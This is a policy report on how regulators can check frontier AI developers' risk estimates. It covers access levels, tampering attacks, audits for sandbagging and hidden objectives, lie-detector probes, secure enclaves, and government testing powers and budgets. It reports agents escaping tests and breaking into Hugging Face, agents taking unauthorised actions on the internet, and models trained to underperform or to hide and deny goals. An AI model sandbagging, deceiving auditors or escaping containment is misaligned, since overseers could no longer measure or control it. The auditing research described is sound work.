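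Of the banks that expert regulators leave alone, 60% are good, however sophisticated banks become. Less able regulators match that figure when banks are no more sophisticated than the regulators. As banks become more sophisticated than these regulators, the figure falls towards 50%, the share the regulators would get by choosing at random which banks to leave alone.

In this model, the harm comes from less skilled regulators hiding their lack of skill to protect their careers. Regulators with no career to protect would announce that they accept only arguments they can follow. Hakenes and Schnabel show that their decisions would then be as good as the experts', at least if the gap in skill is not too wide. For AI, this is a reason to let reviewers say "you have not convinced us" without being penalized, much as METR did when it found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate.

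Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules, better-paid regulators, or protection from career pressure. For banks, a simple rule might be a minimum level of capital that ignores the bank's own risk calculations. An AI regulator could similarly set a minimum standard for protecting model weights that applies whatever the developer's risk estimate. The model is an explanation of why bank regulation failed before the 2008 crisis, not a test of that explanation. It may also misjudge the incentives of people who review AI, since an evaluator can build a reputation by finding faults. (It leaves out the prospect of a job with the firm, which could push the other way.)

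Some regulators could understand any single document but don't have time to read them all. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes this problem in the US Environmental Protection Agency's pollution rulemaking. The law requires the agency to consider everything participants submit, but doesn't require participants to be brief or selective. Wagner calls this lack of limits "filter failure". Appeal courts, for comparison, limit the length of briefs. She calls the control over decisions that a party can gain through excessive information "information capture". It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when nobody intends to overwhelm them. Public-interest groups drop out when they can no longer afford to keep reading, so the agency loses opposing participants who would have shown it which details mattered.

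Wagner's account undermines Milgrom's assumption that communication takes no time or effort. If a developer responded to a disclosure rule by submitting thousands of pages of raw logs a week before release, it would have withheld nothing, but the reviewer might still miss the page that mattered. Wagner's remedies include limits on what participants submit and appointed advocates for groups that cannot take part. An AI regulator might ask for a short argument that links each claim to its evidence, and keep the right to demand the underlying files.

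The comparison with pollution rules is loose, because many parties compete to shape a rule, whereas a model review may involve one company and a handful of reviewers. So far, outsiders such as Representative Casar have complained of getting too little information from AI companies rather than too much. Industry influence may even be useful in one respect. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models officials whose preferences an industry can shift, and finds that the chance to shift them can lead the industry to produce more information.

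### When the developer does not know either

In most of the formal models of disclosure and persuasion above, the firm knows its own risk well. AI developers may not, since even specialists disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophic outbreak. Some of the apparent information asymmetry is therefore ignorance that the firm and the regulator share.

The distinction changes what disclosure can achieve. Suppose again that a risk lies between 0 and 1, and that the developer's private evidence accounts for a quarter of the variation in it. If the developer disclosed all its evidence, the regulator's average squared error would fall from about 0.083 to about 0.063. Only new research could reduce the rest. Fines would not help much either, because a developer whose testers honestly failed to bring out a model's full ability believes its report is true.

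Shared ignorance also makes it easier for a developer to hide bad news. In Dye's model, the more likely a developer is to have no evidence, the more results informed developers can hide. If that probability, z, rises from 0.25 to 0.64, the share of informed developers that stay silent rises from a third to 44%.

A developer may choose not to learn everything it could about a risk. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender must pay for information before reporting. The sender then reports everything it learns, because it never pays for detail it couldn't credibly report. A developer that could credibly report only "low" or "high" risk would pay to find out which one applied and nothing more. A regulator that wants finer information would have to require the tests or run them itself.

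The objection also doesn't cover facts about the developer's own conduct. A company may not know how likely a catastrophe is, but it can find out which tests it ran, how long its staff spent on them, and when its filters were off. A regulator can demand records of these facts and punish false ones even if the risk stays uncertain. An outside test can add evidence about what nobody yet knows, which no disclosure rule would have extracted. In AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5, for example, the unauthorised actions happened during the test, so Anthropic had no earlier record of them to hand over.

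## What model access, data and compute let a reviewer detect

Outside testers can find risks that the developer has missed, but how much they find depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: how deeply evaluators can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to work.

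Access to a model falls into three rough levels. Black-box access covers only the model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives each possible next word. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the model's weights or its activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Researchers draw these lines differently. Charnock and colleagues count simple further training as grey-box, while *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as white-box.

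A reviewer with deeper access may still lack shallower kinds, such as the ability to query a model. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the incident, but they could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026).

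### Outputs and probabilities

Black-box tests are much better at proving that a model can do something than that it can't, because one working answer is enough to prove that it can. Testers only ever try a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour they find is therefore a lower bound on the worst the model could do, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) points out.

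When Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024, outside audits of the leading proprietary models had mostly examined only outputs. They argued that this was too little for a rigorous audit, because results depend heavily on which inputs the auditors think of, and auditors cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the answers without correcting the underlying fault. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, were more favourable to black-box access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit because it yields evidence about the actual system and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. They did not settle when an auditor needs more access than that.

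Seeing the probabilities a model assigns to its answers mainly saves a reviewer effort. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions, and the model has a 30% chance of picking the right answer to each. If a reviewer asks every question once, luck will typically move the score about 4.6 percentage points from 30% (the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100)). A reviewer who can read the probability of each correct answer gets exactly 30% from the same 100 queries. The gain is larger for rare answers. If the model gives a dangerous answer one time in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, but could read its probability from a single query. This works best for short answers, because a long answer can be worded in too many ways for a reviewer to add up all their probabilities.

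### Activations, weights and further training

Activations can provide evidence that something is absent, which outputs rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. An auditor with only outputs can collect conversations in which it doesn't, but may have missed the ones in which it does. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. The auditor would still have to rule out that the classifiers were too weak.

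With the weights, or a service that trains the model on request, a reviewer can also test whether a dangerous ability is gone or only suppressed. Che and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and applied eight methods meant to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They then tried to restore that knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that altered the model's activations or weights. The table shows the share of questions that some of the resulting models answered correctly on a biology test.

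| Method of removal | After removal | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

Tampering recovered nearly all of the capability that representation rerouting appeared to remove. Tests using prompts alone would have missed this, because the model scored close to chance on them. Only tamper attack resistance held up well, and it left the model with trouble writing fluently. Attacks that trained the model further were especially effective, and needed at most 16 steps and 128 examples.

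Customers of a closed model usually cannot retrain it freely, so the last column may overstate what they could get out of it today. It is still a useful, cautious guess at what better prompts might achieve later. The best result from further training matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models, and matched or beat separate attacks that AISI had kept secret from most of the team on 60 of 65. The exceptions mean this result is not a true ceiling, and every model in the experiment was derived from the same small model. Tampering also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks, so deeper access can partly make up for having less compute.

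Further training may matter most if a model hides its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), one team trained some models to underperform on purpose and another team tried to identify them. Reading outputs did not expose the models that imitated a weaker one. Activations gave better evidence but also produced false alarms. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved honest models too. A reviewer could therefore use such training to correct a capability score that was too low, but could not tell from the improvement alone whether the model had been sandbagging.

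### Unsafeguarded versions, training data and records

Which version of the model a reviewer gets can matter as much as how deeply they can inspect it. In the invented misuse estimate, q was the chance that the safeguards fail and u was the added chance of disaster if they do. A reviewer who has only the public version and gets a refusal can't tell whether the safeguards worked or the model had nothing useful to offer. Sending the same prompts to a version without safeguards shows which explanation is right. Charnock and colleagues class access to such a version as black-box access, though developers guard these versions closely.

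The reviewer also needs to know that the tested version is the one on sale. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more capable one. It compares this with Volkswagen's cars, whose software recognised an official emissions test. An arbitrary identification number for each version would help reviewers compare results without disclosing how the model works, provided they could trust the number.

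Access to training data helps a reviewer interpret a model's results. Bucknall and colleagues recall that GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a specialist graphics language. The drawing is less impressive if the training data contained many similar ones. A reviewer checking a risk claim likewise needs to know whether the model worked out a dangerous step or repeated it from a text. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access (queries through the developer's interface) did not. We cannot tell from that comparison whether the weights or the data made the difference.

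Internal records show things that no test of the model can, such as when the filters were running and which earlier tests gave conflicting results. A reviewer with the developer's own code can also start further training much sooner, because it needs carefully chosen settings that Casper and colleagues say can take weeks to find.

Time is often the tightest limit. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with so little time can usually run existing tests but not design new ones or repeat those that failed. The code also calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose black-box access with little information for minor updates, rising to white-box access with comprehensive information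 for a large increase in capability.

### How far queries and computing power can replace access

Goyal and colleagues measured how far model access, data and compute can substitute for one another. They simulated audits with a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and the probe's size, which was their only measure of compute. They trained a probe for every combination and scored it on examples not used in its training.

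One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The audited models were 1,650 small classifiers. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes also reduced the error. One would expect queries to help more than deeper access, because the gap is a property of the outputs. The failure rate of a safeguard against a fixed set of attacks is also a property of outputs, so a reviewer checking q would probably gain more from extra trials than from activations.

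The results were very different when the probe was used to detect a dishonest developer. The developer answered some queries with the model's response to a similar input that led to the opposite prediction, and the probe had to identify these false responses. Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

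With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probe had an AUROC of about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it had. This is because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 (hidden layers are the model's intermediate stages of calculation). The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps details of the input that later layers lose.

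The task closest to frontier AI was detecting lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models were told either to be truthful or to deceive, then judged whether statements were true. The probe received the question and reply but not the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, it scored 0.90 on average. With one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Starting from 100 transcripts and no hidden layers, adding one layer therefore helped slightly more than using thirty times as many transcripts. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

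These trade-offs differ between models. Enough transcripts could make up for the missing hidden layers on the Mistral model, but not on the other three. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over access, data and compute together, so that a company that refuses to show activations could offer more queries instead. A reviewer should accept that offer only if more queries can answer the question under review. In the manipulation task, for example, even a million extra yes-or-no predictions would not have helped.

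### When deeper access does not help

The lie detectors did much worse on types of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new settings, a model chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and the probes for two of the language models did no better than chance. Extra transcripts often made scores on new types of lies slightly worse, and extra layers sometimes did too. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. If a developer cites a detector's score in a risk report, a reviewer should therefore ask which types of lies the developer tested it on.

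A high score can also mislead when lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 could catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 were a lie, this detector would catch 90 of the 100 lies in 100,000 replies but also flag 4,995 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the replies it flagged would be lies.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found another case in which white-box access helped less than hoped. They trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and to deny them when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model with different sets of tools and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the audited model then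 continued as plain text. This tool doesn't require access to the model's internals, but it does require a way to prompt the model outside the chat format, which a normal chat window doesn't offer.

None of the white-box tools did as well. One that altered the activations to make the model more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues observed that the agent sometimes neglected a tool, could not tell its useful output from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a skilled human team might have made better use of the activations. But a reviewer who gets white-box access and lacks people who can interpret the model's internals may still gain very little.

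In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answers, which made the auditor's task easier than it would be in a frontier risk review. Goyal and colleagues could train their probes on labelled lies, and Sheshadri and colleagues could check every guess, but nobody has a labelled set of AI catastrophes. The fairness and manipulation tasks also used classifiers with only five inputs, and the probes for the lie task had no more than 30,000 parameters. The results can help a reviewer decide which access to ask for, but the reviewer can't use them to estimate the probability of disaster or the cost of running a frontier model through thousands of long tasks.

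### Why developers withhold access

Developers have several reasons to refuse access. Leading models cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train, and a thief who copied the weights would avoid that cost. Governments also worry about theft, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues add that details of a model's design or training could help competitors, and that training data may contain personal information protected by privacy law. They also mention the less creditable motive of shielding the company from copyright claims by keeping its data secret.

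Even limited access can expose a company's secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use output probabilities to work out parts of a model's design, and that an evaluator who reviews several companies might carry know-how between them. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, citing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026).

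Casper and colleagues accept that leaks are a real danger but think developers can reduce the risk to a level they already tolerate. A company could let auditors run white-box tests through an interface that never releases the weights. Auditors could first write and debug their tests on a mock model. Those who need full access could sign contracts that forbid disclosure and work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Casper and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

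Most of these measures protect only the developer. If a test runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the questions. They could then end up in the training data of the next model, which would score well without being safer or more capable. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. Evaluators often have to rely on the company's promise that it keeps no logs.

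### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is meant to protect both the developer's model weights and the evaluator's test questions. It is a part of a computer in which the processor encrypts everything held in memory, using keys that even the cloud company operating the machine cannot read. The processor also signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running, and the developer and evaluator each check that it matches software they trust. They then send in the weights and questions over encrypted connections, approve the code that will run, and receive only the results they agreed to release. To look inside, someone would have to exploit a flaw in the software, or the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude.

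*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports the first use of this method to test one organisation's proprietary model on another's secret questions. The model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the questions came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, assessed the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own questions. A 2024 trial with AISI and Anthropic had used only GPT-2, a far older and weaker model, and five rows of test data.

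Encryption slows the computation by less than 5%. Legal agreements and checking code now take more effort than the hardware. The protection was also incomplete. Rebuilding the model entirely from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it could not inspect. AVERI also still had to trust Google, whose model it was testing, because Google supplied the cloud and the service that verified the fingerprint. Flash Lite ran on a single chip, but the largest models would need a cluster of protected machines, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

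An enclave can show which model the evaluator tested. Showing that customers get the same model would require the developer's ordinary servers to produce a matching fingerprint.

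## The access and resources that governments have

The European Commission's AI Office can legally demand access to a frontier model. The two government evaluation institutes, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, have to ask for it. The US government has stopped or delayed releases through export controls and private requests, but it did so without a published method for judging a model's risk.

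### Testing by agreement in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets models early. A government minister told the House of Lords in June that it was one of only a handful of organisations to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI also gets less restricted versions than customers do. It runs cybersecurity tests with some safety filters switched off and with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*.

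No law guarantees any of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on developers' goodwill because it cannot make them share a model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, also warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not ensure early access, reports of incidents, or any response when AISI and a company assess a model differently. If AISI concluded that a risk the developer rated "low" should be "high", the developer would not have to change the rating or delay the release.

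The AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers. It also warned that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Tests just before release come too late for those risks, and they never happen for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

In September 2026 AISI's access to new models depended on the US government. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, because it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted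 a model. The Financial Times also reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. A delay that long can use up all the time available for testing before a release. A British law might not have helped much, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction.

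In August, AISI itself paused its highest-risk cyber tests after AI agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of them. It tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its evaluation work (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 during the pause, so AISI is unlikely to have run its riskiest tests on that model just before release. A government that wants to test dangerous abilities therefore has to pay for containment as well as for staff and computers.

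### What AISI has found

AISI's published findings are mostly about what models can do and how people can bypass the models' safeguards. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say its pre-release tests identified dozens of vulnerabilities. In April 2026 AISI showed that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from its work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

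The AI Security Institute has also compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

In the invented misuse estimate, u measures only the danger that the developer's model adds. As open models catch up, attackers can do more without the developer's model, so u falls even though the world has become more dangerous. A reviewer should therefore ask which other models the developer assumed an attacker could use.

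In early December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated network called Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes it as a hardened copy of a company's systems with no planted route for an attacker. The models got in without human guidance. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) calls it the hardest such test that AISI has built. If new models can already beat it, it will be less useful for measuring how much better their successors are.

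On 29 November the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). AISI told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It believed, while stressing its uncertainty, that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

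Neither passage that Burnham read out contains a probability, so it would be hard to tell from them whether AISI thinks the risk is higher than Anthropic's "low". Burnham responded with four principles. One is that independent experts, possibly based inside the companies, should be able to check how developers manage risk.

### Requests and orders in the United States

CAISSI also gets access by agreement. In May 2026 it reached voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

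On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that went further, calling for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the government up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out making this a licensing regime, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Thirty days would be an improvement on the week or so that outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it is a maximum, and developers can decline to take part.

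Trump gave much of the new testing to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must maintain a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Senator Ted Budd's office, 2026). Budd's description covers only cyber abilities, so the process may not include a comparable test of a developer's risk estimate for biological weapons or misalignment.

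By early August the White House had completed the framework for its reviews of AI models before release but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The framework was expected to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The reviews apply only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), and it was unclear how the government would enforce them.

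Budd wrote his letter in June because of reports that officials had told CAISSI to stop publishing its test results. He asked them to let it resume publishing, pointing to its earlier work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. But if CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its results agree with a developer's, and other reviewers can't learn from its methods.

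The US government acted before it had a framework. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reported that in June the government placed an export control order on Anthropic, and the company withdrew Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models at the time. About two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

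A government can block a release even when companies are not required to give it access to their models. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and officials can use them without estimating how likely a harm is or saying which part of a company's estimate they reject. Anthropic released new versions of both models on 1 September. No method had been published, so the public could not judge whether the June order had been too strict or whether the new versions were any safer.

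Control over releases did not give every agency access. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that CISA, which is supposed to defend critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Mythos weeks after its release in the spring.

### The EU's legal powers

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the three main ones. The Office can demand documents. It can evaluate a model, using independent experts if necessary, and request access to it through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the market.

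On paper, this is the strongest right of access in the three jurisdictions. The wording may be broad enough to cover a model's weights, though it does not name them. Source code could also be useful, because without it an outsider who wants to train a model further can spend weeks finding the right settings.

However, the office can normally evaluate a model only if the documents prove insufficient or if its panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert about a systemic risk. The first condition is poorly suited to errors in elicitation, because these errors do not show up in the documents and the office would have no obvious reason to call the documents insufficient. Whether the office evaluates the model in such cases may therefore depend largely on whether the panel's scientists have tested it themselves.

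The office also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Developers generally have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply. None of the three powers gives the office a set period of access to a model before release. The rules cover models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

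The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. If the office inspected half of all risk estimates and caught only 5% of the false ones it inspected, the maximum fine would still have an expected cost of €225 million for Alphabet, enough to outweigh a €100 million gain from an early release. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the expected cost would be only €7.5 million. The skill of the office's reviewers therefore matters more for smaller developers.

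Even that calculation assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. The Commission opened cases against large online platforms within months of getting similar powers under the Digital Services Act, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph adds that the unit supervising the riskiest models is small and that few independent evaluators are qualified to help it.

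| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to demand a model | None | Access is voluntary, but export controls can block a release | Yes, usually after a request for documents |
| Timing | Often before release, by agreement | Up to 30 days before release | No set period before release |
| Depth of access | Versions with some safety filters disabled | Terms not public | Developer's interface, source code or other technical means |
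| Publication of findings | AISI publishes many results | Cyber results classified; reports of a halt at CAISSI in June 2026 | No settled practice yet; the Commission published preliminary findings about online platforms |

### Budgets

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 financial year, the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings its annual budget to about $15 million. Several people and organisations have proposed more funding.

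| Proposal for CAISSI | Amount a year |
|---|---|
| Bill before the House of Representatives (H.R. 9363) | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, limited version | $26 million |
| President's request for the 2027 financial year | $27 million |
| Institute for Progress, fully equipped version | $84 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte's estimate of the real need | About $100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up |

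Obernolte sponsors the House bill, which would provide less than the President has requested. He offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

The Institute for Progress thinks a centre with $26 million could run basic tests, and one with $84 million could carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI plan. It based these figures on the cost of staff, computing and other items, after speaking to evaluation organisations. The higher figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* are for a more ambitious body, which would advise the President in emergencies and have its own highly secure computing facility.

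Both organisations want a larger centre, and nobody has measured what it costs to check a frontier risk estimate properly. Still, their estimates and Obernolte's all suggest that the centre needs four to ten times its present budget.

Britain spends much more on AISI, relative to its size, than the United States spends on CAISI. The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year if the United States gave it the same share of the government budget as Britain gives AISI. The Federation puts CAISI's budget at about a tenth of AISI's. That comparison is rough because the Federation lists AISI's £100 million as initial funding, which may have covered more than one year.

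In October the British government announced further spending on AI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Four security programmes will get £415 million in total, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic will also give a new biosecurity laboratory resources worth up to £200 million. In cash, that would pay for more than a hundred trials like Hong and colleagues' $1.9 million one, but "resources" could instead mean model access or computing. If the laboratory tests these companies' models, some of its work will depend on the developers whose estimates it may need to dispute.

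### What computing power buys

Computing power lets a reviewer run a test more times and run each attempt for longer. In the test that led to AISI's pause, AISI ran the same cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and an agent took unauthorised action in 10 of those runs, or about 8%. If every run had the same 8% chance, a reviewer who could do only five runs would have had a 35% chance of seeing the behaviour. About 35 runs would have raised that to 95%. The real chance probably differed between models, so a reviewer testing a model that did this less often would have needed more runs.

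The rarer a behaviour is, the more it costs to find. If each run cost $500 (an invented price), the roughly 3,000 runs needed to catch something that happens once in 1,000 runs would cost $1.5 million for a single task. The Institute for Progress budgets for computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $5.7 million of its $84 million total. If CAISSI spends the same proportion of its present budget, it has about $1 million a year for computing.

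Running more attempts can't make up for stopping each one too early. Suppose an attack has 30 steps, and each takes the model two million tokens. A reviewer who stopped every attempt at 20 million tokens to save money would never see the model get past step ten, though a real attacker might pay for all 30 steps.

A reviewer with a small budget can show that a developer's figure is too low by getting a higher score. A lower score doesn't refute the developer's figure, because the reviewer has probably just spent less. If the developer spent $1 million on its tests, a reviewer with $50,000 is unlikely to get a higher score without better methods or deeper access.

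Kevin Frazier, who directs AI innovation and law at the University of Texas School of Law, thinks that computing costs already limit who can scrutinise AI companies. In Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), he warns of a "tokenocracy" in which only people with tokens and GPUs (the chips that run AI models) can do the necessary research. His example is the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, on which evaluators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote a 91-page report. They were unpaid, did not have all the relevant files, and used $400,000 of credits that OpenAI supplied.

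Testing a model takes far less hardware than training one. The Federation cites an estimate that a government would need 128 to 512 advanced GPUs to evaluate frontier models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000, and xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000, so the testing cluster would be between 0.06% and 3.2% of the size of these. The estimate dates from about 2025, and tests of AI agents have probably become longer since then, but a rich country could still afford the hardware unless the estimate is far too low. Even the $400,000 in Frazier's example is small next to a budget of $100 million.

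The reply is convincing about cost, but it doesn't address Frazier's point about dependence. A government can use its own GPUs to test open-weight models, but they don't help with a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights. Otherwise the reviewer has to use the developer's servers and either pay for tokens or accept them as a gift.

A government that held the weights would also have to pay to secure them. The Federation says they would need protection against theft by other states, and cites researchers who found that neither existing data centres nor AI companies' own facilities are secure enough. Without that protection, it argues, the centre could not safely host models, and its ability to evaluate them would be severely limited. A secure facility also takes a long time to build, so Congress would have to fund it well before the centre could use it.

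### Government findings and developers' ratings

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August, after AISI's report on Claude Mythos 5. This is the closest public evidence that a government test changed a developer's risk estimate. But Anthropic had also just disclosed incidents of its own, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have raised the rating without AISI's report.

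In other cases, a government changed what a company released, or its tests supported the company's own claims. The American actions in June limited access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI's December result fits the "Critical" rating for cybersecurity that OpenAI had given Astra in September.

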